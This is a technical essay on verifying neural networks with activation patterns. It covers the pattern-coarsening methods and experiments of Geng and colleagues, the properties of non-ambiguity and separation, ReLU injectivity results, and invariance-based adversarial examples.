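For the digit 1, Coarsen reduced the list from 745 to 491 neurons and raised coverage from 70.1% to 98.6%. For the digit 4, the list fell from 712 to 506 neurons and coverage rose from 75.2% to 97.5%. On a breast-cancer dataset, with a network of four layers of 32 neurons, one class pattern shrank from 102 neurons to 31 and the other from 93 to 32, while coverage rose from about 81% to about 95%.

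StochCoarsen makes fewer verifier calls by dropping many neurons at once. A try keeps each listed neuron independently with probability θ, and if the verifier accepts the shorter list, the next try starts from there. If a minimal pattern has s neurons, a try keeps all of them with probability θˢ. Setting θ = e^(−1/s) makes this 1/e, so at least about one try in three succeeds. The number of calls then grows in proportion to s·log n for n neurons, instead of n. This helps only if s is small. With s = 480, each try would drop one or two of the 751 neurons on average, and 33 tries could not have removed 219. The experiment presumably dropped more neurons per try than this θ would.

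OptAdvPrune alters training images until the network mislabels them, and keeps only the neurons whose state in some altered image differs from the class pattern. If an altered image differs from a robust pattern in just one listed neuron, that neuron is necessary, because without it the pattern would match the mislabeled image. If the image differs in several, at least one is necessary, and the method keeps them all. The verifier then checks the result, and if the check fails, the method adds more altered images. For one class of the breast-cancer data, the list contained only 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern, so Geng and colleagues go too far in calling it an upper bound on the neurons that matter.

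*Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the work, defines a minimal pattern as the robust pattern with the fewest neurons. Coarsen doesn't guarantee this, because removing neurons in a different order can lead to a shorter list, and the 2025 paper drops the claim. Both versions also keep a neuron if the verifier fails to answer within five minutes, so a faster verifier might remove more of the 480.

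The baseline is uncertain too. The 2025 paper reports that the class patterns for 0 and 1 cover 71.5% and 70.1% of the test images, but the 2023 counts for the same network, δ and digits give 79.1% and 84.5%. Neither version explains the difference. Coarsen's improvement over the 2023 counts is smaller but still considerable. The preprint's figures for the remaining digits are almost all copies of those for 0, 1 and 4, so they are no evidence that the method works equally well on every digit.

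### Did the minimal patterns have a distance limit?

It is unclear from the 2025 paper whether its proofs cover all images or only those near some reference image. Geng and colleagues define success there as pattern robustness, without a distance limit, and give no radius for the digit experiment. Taken literally, this definition means the proofs cover the whole image space. But in the 2024 preprint, either pattern robustness or the distance-bounded version counts as success, and the preprint doesn't specify which one the digit proofs used.

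The earlier results give some reason to suspect that the new proof has a distance limit. In 2023 the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 1 covered 99.0% of the test images of a 1 and had counterexamples within 0.2 of a single image. Coarsen's pattern covers nearly as many, 98.6%, and passes. Both results can be correct, since the two patterns list different neurons. But if the new proof has no distance limit, it is much stronger than the old one, and one would expect the paper to emphasize this more.

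The published comparison of volumes doesn't help much either, and the increase in coverage is better evidence. To estimate the size of a region, Geng and colleagues start from a central training image and change one pixel at a time until the result leaves the region. The limits for all pixels define a box, whose volume they compare with those of other boxes. For the digit 0, Coarsen's box has about 10⁸ times the volume of the original. But a digit image has 784 pixels, so making a box 2.4% wider in each of the 784 directions is enough to multiply its volume by about 10⁸.

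The 2025 paper also illustrates a larger region for ACAS Xu, in a head-on encounter where the previous advice was "clear of conflict". The patterns are for the advice "weak left". Coarsening a few neurons raised the verified pattern's share of the total area from 21.37% to 54.43%. The region has an irregular shape that no single box would match.

### Patterns without a proof

Verifiers can't yet check such patterns on larger image networks. Geng and colleagues learned patterns over the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. They did this for five classes, using OptAdvPrune without calling a verifier. On average, a pattern covered about 40% of the training images of its class.

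Instead of giving a proof, they altered correctly labelled images that follow the pattern, 100 times each, until the network mislabelled them. None of the altered images still followed the pattern. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OptAdvPrune builds its list from neurons that change state under the same two kinds of attack, so one would expect such attacks to produce images that don't follow the pattern. The original class patterns also excluded every altered image, which is more convincing because they don't depend on attacks. However, the attacks only tried to change the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern could look for a mislabelled image that also follows it.

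They also compared heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer, and the maps hardly changed when all neurons outside the pattern were ignored. The neurons in the pattern evidently carry much of the information the network uses, but this doesn't rule out a counterexample.

### Patterns from a decision tree

Prophecy, the tool that Gopinath and colleagues used for the rules about the digits 5 and 2, finds patterns differently. According to Geng and colleagues, it records the states of all neurons in one layer and trains a decision tree on them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here of the form "Is this neuron on?", and each route through it ends in a label. The answers along a route form an activation pattern.

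A tree for the small network might first test h1 and then h3. The route "h1 on, h3 off", which is the same pattern that Coarsen found, always ends in A. The tree does not need to test h2 because it compares inputs with different labels. The route "h1 on, h3 on" ends in a mixture that is two-thirds A and one-third C by area, and no further test of these neurons' states can separate the two classes.

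Inputs of the same class can activate the network in different ways, so each pattern may describe only one way of writing a digit. For example, the pattern for the digit 2 fitted only a small share of the twos. By contrast, the method of Geng and colleagues produces one pattern per class, drawn from all layers, without reference to the other classes. As a result, its patterns cover more of each class but include more neurons.

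Prophecy's proofs hold only within the ranges of pixel and neuron values that the matching training images span, while the proof for the digit 1 covers any image that follows the pattern. A new image that fits Prophecy's rule but has one value outside its range therefore gets no guarantee. The ranges do exclude many meaningless images, and they give the verifier tighter bounds to start from.

### The objection that the proof is circular

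One objection is that a specification learned from a network can only confirm what the network already does. In the small network, it follows from the weights alone that every input with the pattern "h1 on, h3 off" gets label A. If all those inputs really belonged to class B, the proof would still be valid, but the network would misclassify every one of them.

Geng and colleagues reply that there is no better source for a specification than the trained network, since nobody can write one by hand in terms of pixels, as the stop-sign example showed. They suggest that the activation pattern for the digit 1 can serve as a "machine-checkable definition" of that digit. The 2025 paper adds that specifications need their own learning algorithm, and that a box around a training image is a very poor specification.

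The objection overstates the case. People labelled the training images, and those labels determine which inputs go into a class pattern, so some information comes from outside the network. Pattern robustness is also a substantive claim about the network's layers, because a particular set of neuron states is not guaranteed to force a particular label, and the proof can fail, as it did for the digit 9.

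Even so, the claim is about the network, not about digits. The proof adds nothing for any single image, because running the network already gives the label. Larger regions don't change this. The largest possible region for a robust pattern is the set of all images that the network labels 1, and if a pattern matched that set exactly, pattern robustness would mean only that every image labelled 1 gets the label 1. Coarsening a pattern to raise its coverage therefore makes the proof apply to more real images, but also brings it closer to a tautology.

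Local robustness also depends on the network's weights, but there is a reason to want it that doesn't depend on the network. If a change to an image of a 1 is too small to see, the altered image is still a 1. That reason doesn't apply to a pattern region, where two images can look completely different. The only evidence connecting the region to real digits is the count of test images, which is not a proof. The distance-bounded version restores some of the connection if the radius is small, but this is already doubtful at 0.3, which is large enough to turn black pixels visibly grey.

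Geng and colleagues print a test image that people labelled 7 and that, according to the caption, follows the verified pattern for 1. They think the label is wrong and that most people would also read the image as a 1, in which case the pattern is right. If the label is correct, the proof guarantees that the network makes this mistake. Pattern robustness holds in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether the label is correct.

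The caption is probably mistaken. By the paper's counts, no image of another digit follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99, which is the pattern that was verified. Eight do at δ = 1, and the appendix shows an image labelled 7 among its examples for that value. The image most likely follows the looser pattern at δ = 1, for which Marabou found counterexamples. The paper also suggests that, apart from such noisy images, all images of a digit follow its pattern. That can't be true at δ = 0.99, because more than 2,000 test images don't follow the pattern of their own digit, and very few of those can have wrong labels.

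Using patterns to monitor a running network avoids the objection. The monitor checks whether each new input follows the pattern of the label it receives, and raises an alarm if it doesn't. The 2024 preprint cites work by Lukina and others that uses activation patterns in this way to detect inputs of unknown classes. With the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99, the monitor would flag every test image of another digit that the network labels 1, but it would also raise up to 176 false alarms on the 1,135 test images of a 1. Counting alarms on labelled images is enough to judge whether this trade-off is acceptable, even for networks like VGG-19 that are too large to verify.

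## Non-ambiguity: no input fits the patterns of two classes

If one image follows the patterns for both 1 and 7, a monitor of this kind accepts it whichever of the two labels the network gives. Geng and colleagues therefore also ask that class patterns exclude each other. Non-ambiguity is the requirement that no input follows the class patterns of two different classes. With Pᵢ for the pattern of class i, this means

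for every x and all classes i ≠ j: if x follows Pᵢ, then x does not follow Pⱼ

Non-ambiguity means that the pattern regions of two different classes do not overlap (Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅). Unlike the earlier properties, it involves neither scores nor labels.

### Patterns that conflict openly and patterns that don't

Comparing the two lists is often enough, because no input can follow both patterns if one requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. In the small network, the three known class members used earlier gave the pattern "h1 on, h2 off". Their mirror images, (0.1, 0.5), (0.35, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.95), give "h1 off, h2 on". These patterns conflict on h1, so no input fits both. This argument needs no solver and works for a network of any size.

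Two patterns can also exclude each other when they have no neuron in common. "h1 on" means x1 > x2 and "h2 on" means x2 > x1, so no input follows both. "h1 on" and "h3 on" have no neuron in common either, but the input (1, 0.9) follows both, with h1 = 0.1 and h3 = 0.9. The lists of neurons aren't enough to tell these cases apart. Doing so requires the weights and, in a large network, a solver.

In their 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues write that the property "doesn't hold" if one pattern activates a neuron that the other deactivates, because a single input can't both activate and deactivate it. Their reason is correct, but it shows that the property holds trivially. In their experiments, they correctly count such pairs as "trivial cases" of a proof.

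The other slip is a misprint in an example with six neurons and 20 points in two classes. In this table, + means on, − means off and a dot marks a free neuron:

| Class | Neuron states | Points | Pattern as printed | Correct pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + − − + − + | 8 | + · − + − + | + · − + − + |
| 0 | + + − + − + | 2 | same | same |
| 1 | + + − − + − | 7 | · + − + − · | · + − − + · |
| 1 | − + − − + − | 2 | same | same |
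| 1 | + + − − + + | 1 | same | same |

The fourth neuron is off and the fifth is on for all ten class 1 points, so the fourth and fifth signs of the printed class 1 pattern should be − and +. As printed, the patterns for the two classes don't conflict on any neuron. No class 1 point fits the printed class 1 pattern, and two class 0 points fit both patterns. With the correct signs, the patterns conflict on two neurons, and either conflict is enough to ensure that no input fits both.

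### The query

When no neuron conflicts, the verifier looks for an input that follows both patterns:

there is an x with: total > 0 for every neuron that Pᵢ or Pⱼ lists as on, and total ≤ 0 for every neuron that Pᵢ or Pⱼ lists as off

The query places no condition on the output, so it can leave out the output layer. The order of the two classes doesn't matter, so K classes need K(K − 1)/2 checks, or 45 for ten digits. Proving pattern robustness for all ten digits takes 90 queries, one for each combination of pattern and wrong label.

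With a single hidden layer, the query is a linear program, no matter how many neurons the patterns leave free. For example, "h1 on" requires x1 − x2 > 0 and "h2 on" requires x2 − x1 > 0. Adding these gives 0 > 0, so no input fits both patterns. With more layers, a neuron's total depends on which earlier neurons are on, so the verifier may have to split on neurons that neither pattern lists. It never has to split on free neurons in the last hidden layer, because nothing in the query depends on them.

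Two patterns together also leave fewer neurons free than one. At δ = 0.99, the patterns for 0 and 1 include 751 and 745 of the network's 1,024 neurons. Geng and colleagues' overlap ratios imply that about 610 neurons appear in both. If the patterns agree on all of these, about 138 neurons remain free, roughly half as many as in the pattern robustness query for the digit 1.

As with the forbidden misclassifications, it matters whether the query uses "greater than" or "at least". An appendix to the 2023 paper has an example with two inputs between 0 and 0.3 and the patterns "v0 on" and "v2 off", where the totals are

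v0 = 0.1·x0 − 0.6·x1,  v2 = 4.2·x0 − 4.2·x1

v0 is on only when x0 is greater than 6·x1, and v2 is off only when x0 is at most x1. No input in the range satisfies both conditions, so the patterns are disjoint. But the printed query requires only v0 ≥ 0, and the input (0, 0) satisfies the query. A verifier could therefore return this input as a counterexample even though v0 is off there. Geng and colleagues use the strict "v0 > 0" for a similar query in their conference slides. The looser condition cannot produce a false proof, but it can produce a false counterexample, which can be detected by running the network on it.

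### How difficult the solver's part is

Most verifiers start by bounding each neuron separately, which misses relations like the one between h1 and h2. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks to exploit this weakness. Their neurons come in pairs that can't both be off, whereas h1 and h2 can't both be on. Each neuron on its own can still be on or off. To score the right class, the network takes the larger output in each pair and then the smallest of these, so the score is always positive. All other scores are zero, so the network is robust by construction.

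They ran 14 such problems with a limit of 600 seconds each. PyRAT solved all 14, α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT solved 6 and Marabou solved 2. A fifth verifier, nnenum, could not process the networks.

Geng and colleagues used Marabou for non-ambiguity, but the comparison isn't direct because the queries here were robustness queries. In a non-ambiguity query, the conditions on listed first-layer neurons go directly into the linear program, so Marabou would immediately find a contradiction like the one between h1 and h2. The result is more relevant to relations between neurons in deeper layers, which the linear program doesn't contain directly.

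Checking non-ambiguity is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a neuron is stable (always on or always off) is NP-hard. Two non-ambiguity queries would answer that question. A neuron is never on exactly when the pattern listing it as "on" is disjoint from the empty pattern, and never off exactly when the pattern listing it as "off" is disjoint from it.

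Reusing work across the 45 related queries on one network would help. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, extended Marabou to record combinations of neuron states that it has shown to be impossible. A later query on the same network can reuse these records if it only adds conditions to the earlier query. This made the tasks they tried, such as finding the largest radius at which an input is robust, up to 1.9 times faster.

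They didn't try activation patterns. The method should apply to a single pair of digits if someone lowers δ step by step, because a lower δ only adds neurons to the patterns. What Marabou derives for the pair 0 and 1 doesn't generally carry over to the pair 0 and 2, since neither query contains the other's conditions.

### The result for handwritten digits

At δ = 1, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns for every pair of digits, so non-ambiguity fails for all 45 pairs. At δ = 0.99, they proved non-ambiguity for every pair, some by comparing the lists and the rest with Marabou. They don't report how many pairs needed Marabou or show the inputs they constructed at δ = 1, which may well look like noise.

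The failure at δ = 1 implies that no neuron in the network is on for every training image of one digit and off for every training image of another, since such a neuron would make that pair disjoint. At δ = 1, a single odd image is enough to remove a neuron from a digit's pattern. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so at δ = 0.99 a neuron stays in the pattern even if about 60 of them disagree. The patterns therefore include more neurons, and their regions shrink. Lowering δ further only adds conditions, which can't make disjoint regions overlap, so the proofs also cover the patterns at δ = 0.95 and 0.90.

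But lowering δ doesn't always separate two classes. Suppose the known members of class C in the small network are (0.9, 0.8), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.9). At δ = 1 their pattern is "h3 on", which overlaps with class A's pattern, "h1 on, h2 off". At δ = 0.6, two of the three members are enough to list a neuron, and both classes get the same pattern, "h1 on, h2 off, h3 on".

On the digits, separating the patterns reduces the share of test images they cover. About a fifth of the test images follow the pattern of their own digit at δ = 1 but not at δ = 0.99.

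At δ = 0.99, no image can follow two patterns. The 24 recorded cases where an image follows another digit's pattern are therefore 24 different images, none of which follows its own digit's pattern. Another 7,815 test images follow their own digit's pattern, so 7,839 follow exactly one pattern and 2,161 follow none. Reading the digit from the pattern alone would give an answer for 78% of the images, and 0.3% of those answers would disagree with the human label. These figures can't be calculated from the published counts at δ = 1, because some images may follow several patterns.

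### Pattern robustness implies non-ambiguity

Suppose the patterns Pᵢ and Pⱼ of classes i and j are both robust, and some input x follows both. Then F(x)ᵢ > F(x)ⱼ because Pᵢ is robust, and F(x)ⱼ > F(x)ᵢ because Pⱼ is robust. These inequalities contradict each other, so no input follows both patterns. The proof depends on the inequalities being strict. If robustness allowed ties, an input with equal scores for i and j could follow both patterns.

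Therefore, if two patterns overlap, at least one of them is not robust. At δ = 1 the patterns of every pair of digits overlap, so at least nine of the ten patterns are not robust. This conclusion requires no queries about scores.

Non-ambiguity does not imply robustness. For example, if the pattern for A is "h1 on" and the pattern for B is "h2 on", no input follows both, but neither pattern is robust. The input (1, 0.9) follows the pattern for A and (0.9, 1) follows the pattern for B, yet the network labels both inputs C.

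For example, at δ = 0.99, the pattern for the digit 9 is disjoint from the patterns for the other nine digits but is not robust. The counterexample to robustness follows the pattern for 9 but scores at least as high for 4 as for 9. Because the patterns are disjoint, this input can't also follow the pattern for 4, so the two results are consistent.

Non-ambiguity is compatible with any labels, so proving it is no evidence that the labels are right. The query doesn't involve the output layer, so one could replace that layer's weights with random numbers and all 45 proofs would still be valid, although the network's labels would be worthless. Non-ambiguity is a useful test to run before attempting the robustness proofs, since an overlap means that at least one of them must fail. If the robustness proofs for all classes succeed, the test is unnecessary.

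### Is it a prerequisite for sound classification?

Geng and colleagues make the stronger claim that non-ambiguity is "an important prerequisite" for a sound classification result, because without it the predictions for inputs with two different labels "may become indistinguishable".

Their own result on the digits is hard to reconcile with this. Non-ambiguity fails at δ = 1 and holds at δ = 0.99, but the weights are the same and no image's predicted label changes. Only the patterns change, so the property can't be a condition on how well the network classifies.

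Inputs with overlapping patterns can also get different labels, even when they switch on exactly the same neurons, as (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) do in the small network. Conversely, inputs from disjoint regions can have equal scores.

A narrower version of the claim is correct. The proof above shows that a class pattern meant to guarantee a label, or to define a digit, can't overlap with another class's pattern that does the same. Patterns must be non-ambiguous to serve as certificates, but a network can classify well without this property.

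### Whether shortened patterns stay disjoint

Coarsen removes neurons that a robustness proof doesn't need. This makes pattern regions larger, so regions that were disjoint might begin to overlap. It can also remove the open conflicts between patterns. In the small network, the patterns "h1 on, h2 off, h3 off" for A and "h1 off, h2 on, h3 off" for B conflict on h1 and h2. Coarsen can shorten them to "h1 on, h3 off" and "h2 on, h3 off", which don't conflict on any neuron. Their regions are still disjoint, but you can no longer tell by comparing the lists alone.

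If Coarsen checks pattern robustness over the whole input space, no input can fit the patterns of two classes. Coarsen accepts only robust patterns, and two robust patterns are always disjoint.

The guarantee no longer holds if the check covers only inputs near a reference input. For example, with reference inputs (0.9, 0.2) for A and (0.2, 0.9) for B and a radius of 0.2, the network is locally robust around both points, so the proofs succeed without any condition on the neurons. Coarsen then removes every neuron from both lists, which leaves both patterns empty. Every input in the square therefore follows both patterns, even though each pattern passed its check.

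With a distance limit ε, two successful proofs exclude only inputs that follow both patterns and lie within ε of both reference inputs. On MNIST, there may be no such inputs. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so no image lies within ε of both reference images if they come from the training set and ε is below 0.368.

The published proofs for the coarsened digit patterns may not have covered all images. If they didn't, nobody has shown that the coarsened patterns are disjoint. A direct check would settle this, but it would probably be harder than at δ = 0.99 because the shorter lists constrain fewer neurons.

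Geng and colleagues restate non-ambiguity as a requirement in their later work, but they don't report checking it on MNIST, the breast-cancer data or VGG-19. The 2023 paper doesn't report a check for CIFAR-10 either, so MNIST seems to be the only dataset with a published result. The breast-cancer network would be an easy place to start because it has 128 hidden neurons and only one pair of classes.

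For VGG-19 they offer heat maps instead, each made by keeping only the neurons in one class's pattern. Maps for different classes highlight different parts of the same image, which they take as a strong sign that the patterns are "clearly distinguishable". But a few heat maps can't rule out that some image follows two patterns.

Comparing the class patterns directly might prove non-ambiguity without a verifier. The patterns for the five classes list between 691 and 1,978 neurons each, and there are only ten pairs to compare. For each pair, a single neuron that must be on in one pattern and off in the other would prove that no input fits both.

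## When different patterns give the same output

Non-ambiguity concerns one input that follows two patterns. A problem can also arise when two different inputs each follow the pattern of their own class, but the network returns the same output for both. An engineer might therefore want to prove that different activation patterns never lead to the same output.

If "output" means the label, some different activation patterns give the same output in practically every classifier. The small network has six non-empty linear regions and three labels, so at least two regions must share a label. The same is true of any classifier with more non-empty linear regions than classes. This is appropriate, because a classifier is meant to give many different inputs the same label. For example, two people's handwritten sevens may activate different neurons, but both should be labeled 7.

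The claim that different patterns never give the same output makes even less sense for partial patterns. "h1 on" and "h1 on, h3 off" are different patterns, but every input that matches the longer one also matches the shorter one. The claim is reasonable only for patterns that belong to different classes.

### Label separation and score separation

Let Rᵢ and Rⱼ be the pattern regions of two classes. Label separation is the requirement that no label occurs in both:

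for every x in Rᵢ and every y in Rⱼ: label(x) ≠ label(y)

Score separation is the requirement that no list of scores occurs in both:

for every x in Rᵢ and every y in Rⱼ: F(x) ≠ F(y)

Here F(x) is the whole list, so a difference in one score is enough. Together with pattern robustness and non-ambiguity, these properties form a chain:

both patterns robust ⇒ label separation ⇒ score separation ⇒ non-ambiguity

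If both patterns are robust, every input in Rᵢ gets label i and every input in Rⱼ gets label j, so the labels differ. If the labels always differ, the scores differ too, because inputs with equal scores get the same label. (This assumes a fixed rule for ties, such as choosing the tied class listed first.) Score separation also rules out any input x that follows both patterns, because setting y = x would give a pair with equal scores.

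None of the three implications can be reversed:

- **Label separation without robustness.** Take "h1 on, h3 off" for class A and "h2 on" for class B. The network labels everything in the region for A as A, and everything in the region for B as B or C. The regions share no label, but (0.9, 1) follows the pattern for B and gets label C.
- **Score separation without label separation.** Take "h1 on, h2 off, h3 off" for A and "h1 on, h2 off, h3 on" for C. The inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0.1) follow different patterns and both get label A. Their scores can't coincide, because C's score is zero in one region and positive in the other.
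- **Non-ambiguity without score separation.** Keep those two patterns, but replace C's score with the constant 0.5. The hidden neurons haven't changed, so the regions are still disjoint. Yet (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5) now both have the scores A = 0.8, B = 0 and C = 0.5.

The chain is also useful in reverse. For the handwritten digits at δ = 1, all 45 pairs of patterns overlap, so label separation and score separation fail for every pair, and no further queries are needed. In the other direction, Geng and colleagues report shortened patterns for the digits 0, 1 and 4. If the proofs for these patterns cover all images, which is unclear, both kinds of separation follow for the three pairs of these digits.

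### The queries

Label separation compares two inputs, but a verifier can examine them one at a time because there are finitely many labels. For each region and each label, it checks whether any input in the region gets that label. The property holds if no label is possible in both regions. For ten digits, with one region per digit, 100 ordinary queries are enough to check all 45 pairs of regions.

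Most of this work is unnecessary when a pattern is known to be robust. At δ = 0.99, every image that follows the pattern for 1 gets label 1. Proving that no other digit's pattern leads to the same output therefore takes nine queries, each checking that no image following one of those patterns gets label 1.

Scores can take infinitely many values, so score separation needs a two-copy query:

there are x in Rᵢ and y in Rⱼ with: F(x)ₖ = F(y)ₖ for every class k

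*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query format that can express this, because a query can include several copies of a network and set conditions on hidden neurons.

If both patterns fix the state of every neuron, each copy is linear and the query is a single linear program. With the patterns for A and C above, the equation for C's score is 0 = y1 + y2 − 1, but y must switch h3 on, which requires y1 + y2 > 1, so the query is unsatisfiable. With partial patterns, the query includes the free neurons from both copies. The patterns for 0 and 1 at δ = 0.99 leave 273 and 279 neurons free, so there are up to 2⁵⁵² cases. The non-ambiguity query for the same pair leaves only about 138 neurons free.

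Score separation is also fragile when two regions touch. The input (0.6, 0.4) has h3 off and scores A = 0.4 and C = 0. The input (0.6, 0.4001) has h3 on and scores A = 0.3998 and C = 0.0001. Pairs closer to the border have even closer scores. As with non-ambiguity, a solver that accepts totals of exactly zero can return a false counterexample, here (0.6, 0.4) for both copies. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores would make the guarantee hold despite rounding, but touching regions cannot meet that requirement because a ReLU network's scores change continuously.

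### Layers that never merge two inputs

One can also ask about collisions without mentioning patterns, by asking whether a network's scores are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different scores. If they were, disjoint pattern regions could never share scores, so non-ambiguity and score separation would be equivalent.

An image classifier can't give every image a different set of scores. Within one linear region, the ten scores of a digit classifier are weighted sums of 784 pixels, so there are at least 774 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting any score. Even the small network, which has more scores than inputs, gives (0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2) identical scores. Both inputs activate only h1, so they have the same activation pattern and don't violate score separation.

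Research on injectivity mostly concerns single layers and generators, whose outputs have more numbers than their inputs. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) show that a layer without added constants is injective exactly when, for every input, the weight vectors of the neurons whose totals are at least zero span the input space, meaning that their weighted sums can produce any vector in it. A neuron that is off outputs zero whatever its total, so the remaining neurons have to determine the input.

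A layer with n inputs therefore needs at least 2n neurons. Take an input x for which no total is exactly zero. At least n neurons must be on at x and at least n at −x. Without constants, switching from x to −x reverses the sign of every total, so no neuron is on at both.

A layer of exactly 2n neurons can be injective if they come in opposite pairs, ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), because subtracting one from the other gives back t. In the small network, h1 and h2 are such a pair, but h3 has no partner. Adding h4 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) makes the layer injective, since then

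x1 − x2 = h1 − h2,  x1 + x2 = 1 + h3 − h4

This example also reveals a mistake in the paper. Puthawala and colleagues state that a layer with constants can be tested for injectivity after deleting the weights of every neuron with a negative constant. Here that would delete h3 and leave three neurons, too few for two inputs, so the layer would fail the test even though it is injective.

A layer with random weights needs many more neurons to be injective than one with weights in opposite pairs. Each random neuron is on with probability one half, so about n of 2n neurons are on for a typical input, but injectivity depends on the input with the fewest active neurons. Puthawala and colleagues proved that, for large layers with normally distributed weights, injectivity almost never holds with 3.3 or fewer neurons per input dimension and almost always holds with 10.5 or more. Xie (2026), in *The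 Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proves that there is one sharp threshold between 4 and 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698. For 784 pixels, that is about 5,250 neurons, compared with 1,568 in opposite pairs.

These results cover all real inputs, so a layer can fail the test without merging any inputs that matter. For example, a layer that copies its n inputs is injective on positive numbers with only n neurons. That exception doesn't apply to the digit network for which Geng and colleagues learned their patterns, because its first layer has 256 neurons for 784 pixels and therefore merges some images.

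### How hard it is to decide

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether one ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each neuron has at most two inputs. Confirming that a layer is not injective is easy, because it takes only one region where the active weight vectors fail to span the input space. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for every injective layer, and no fast method can decide every case unless P = NP.

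They also give an algorithm that searches for a region where the layer merges inputs, which is practical when the number of inputs d is small. At each step it either finds such a region or picks at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be on in any such region, and tries each in turn. Every choice adds an independent weight vector, and d of these span the space, so the search is at most d choices deep. That gives at most about (d + 1)ᵈ cases, which is 7,776 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10²²⁷⁰ for an MNIST image. The algorithm assumes that the layer has no constants, which they justify with the faulty rule about deleting neurons. The hardness result doesn't depend on that rule.

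Depth makes the problem harder. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show this by turning an ordinary verification problem into a question about injectivity. Suppose we want to know whether a network f with one output is ever positive. Add an input t and build

g(x, t) = (x, t − 2·ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − f(x)))

Since g copies x to its output, two inputs can collide only if they have the same x and different t. Where f(x) ≤ 0, the last output always increases with t, so no inputs collide. Where f(x) > 0, the last output rises, falls and rises again as t increases, and it equals −f(x) at both t = −f(x) and t = f(x). So g is injective exactly when f is never positive, and any program that decides injectivity can also solve this verification problem.

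With two or more hidden layers, a small d therefore no longer limits the running time in the same way. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, any algorithm's running time must depend on the network's size raised to a power that grows with d. With one layer, d affects the running time only through a separate factor, (d + 1)ᵈ.

### Images that change class while the output stays the same

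Collisions between images are unavoidable, and most are probably harmless. They matter when a person would put the two images in different classes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an image an invariance-based adversarial example if it has been changed so that a person would put it in a different class but the network's output is the same.

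To find such images, they built a classifier that is invertible up to its last step. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, uses some of them as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image has exactly the same scores as the first image but looks like the second. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all 1,000 scores stayed the same while the visible object changed.

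The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to ordinary networks of the time such as VGG-19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%), but higher than the deeper ResNet50 (24.7%). A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on ResNet152, which isn't built to be invertible, although the scores matched only approximately. Keeping all the information about the input in the hidden layers doesn't prevent collisions if the scores use only part of it.

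Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding any features that predict the class, but not for using all of them. They added a second classifier that predicts the class from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make it fail. To test this, they marked each training digit with a single pixel whose position indicated the class, then left the pixel out at test time. The error rate was 57.1% for their network with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new objective. The paper's headline improvement of about 38 points compares the new version with a ResNet, which has a different design.

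If only the labels have to match, such a collision is trivial to find, because any 3 that the network labels 8 shares its label with a correctly classified 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore limit how far the image may change. They start with a correctly classified image x and look for an image x* within ε of it that people see as a different digit but the network labels the same.

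Their program takes an MNIST image, looks for the closest image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and uses it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified the results. The table gives the share of altered images for which at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit:

| Largest change to any pixel | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
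|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tried the images with a change of 0.4 on a network proven locally robust at that radius on 87% of the MNIST test images. On the 100 images from the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proofs are valid, so wherever one applies, the network is guaranteed to keep the old label, which is wrong if the image now shows another digit. A radius of 0.4 was always doubtful on MNIST, because boxes that large overlap around the closest training images of different digits.

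Training for robustness made this failure more common, as Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. On images where a change of 0.3 altered people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. The sample is small, since these were only about a fifth of the 100 images.

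A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as perfect classification. If images of the same class were always closer to each other than to images of other classes under such a measure, one could classify any image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

Label separation doesn't prevent these attacks either. Suppose someone alters an image of a 3 so that it shows a 5, and the network still outputs 3. If the pattern for 5 is robust, every image that follows it gets label 5, so the altered image doesn't follow it. The patterns for 3 and 5 can therefore remain separated while the network misclassifies the image.

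### Different prompts, different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give a language model different hidden states at the last token. This hidden state is the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token, and "almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights at the start of training.

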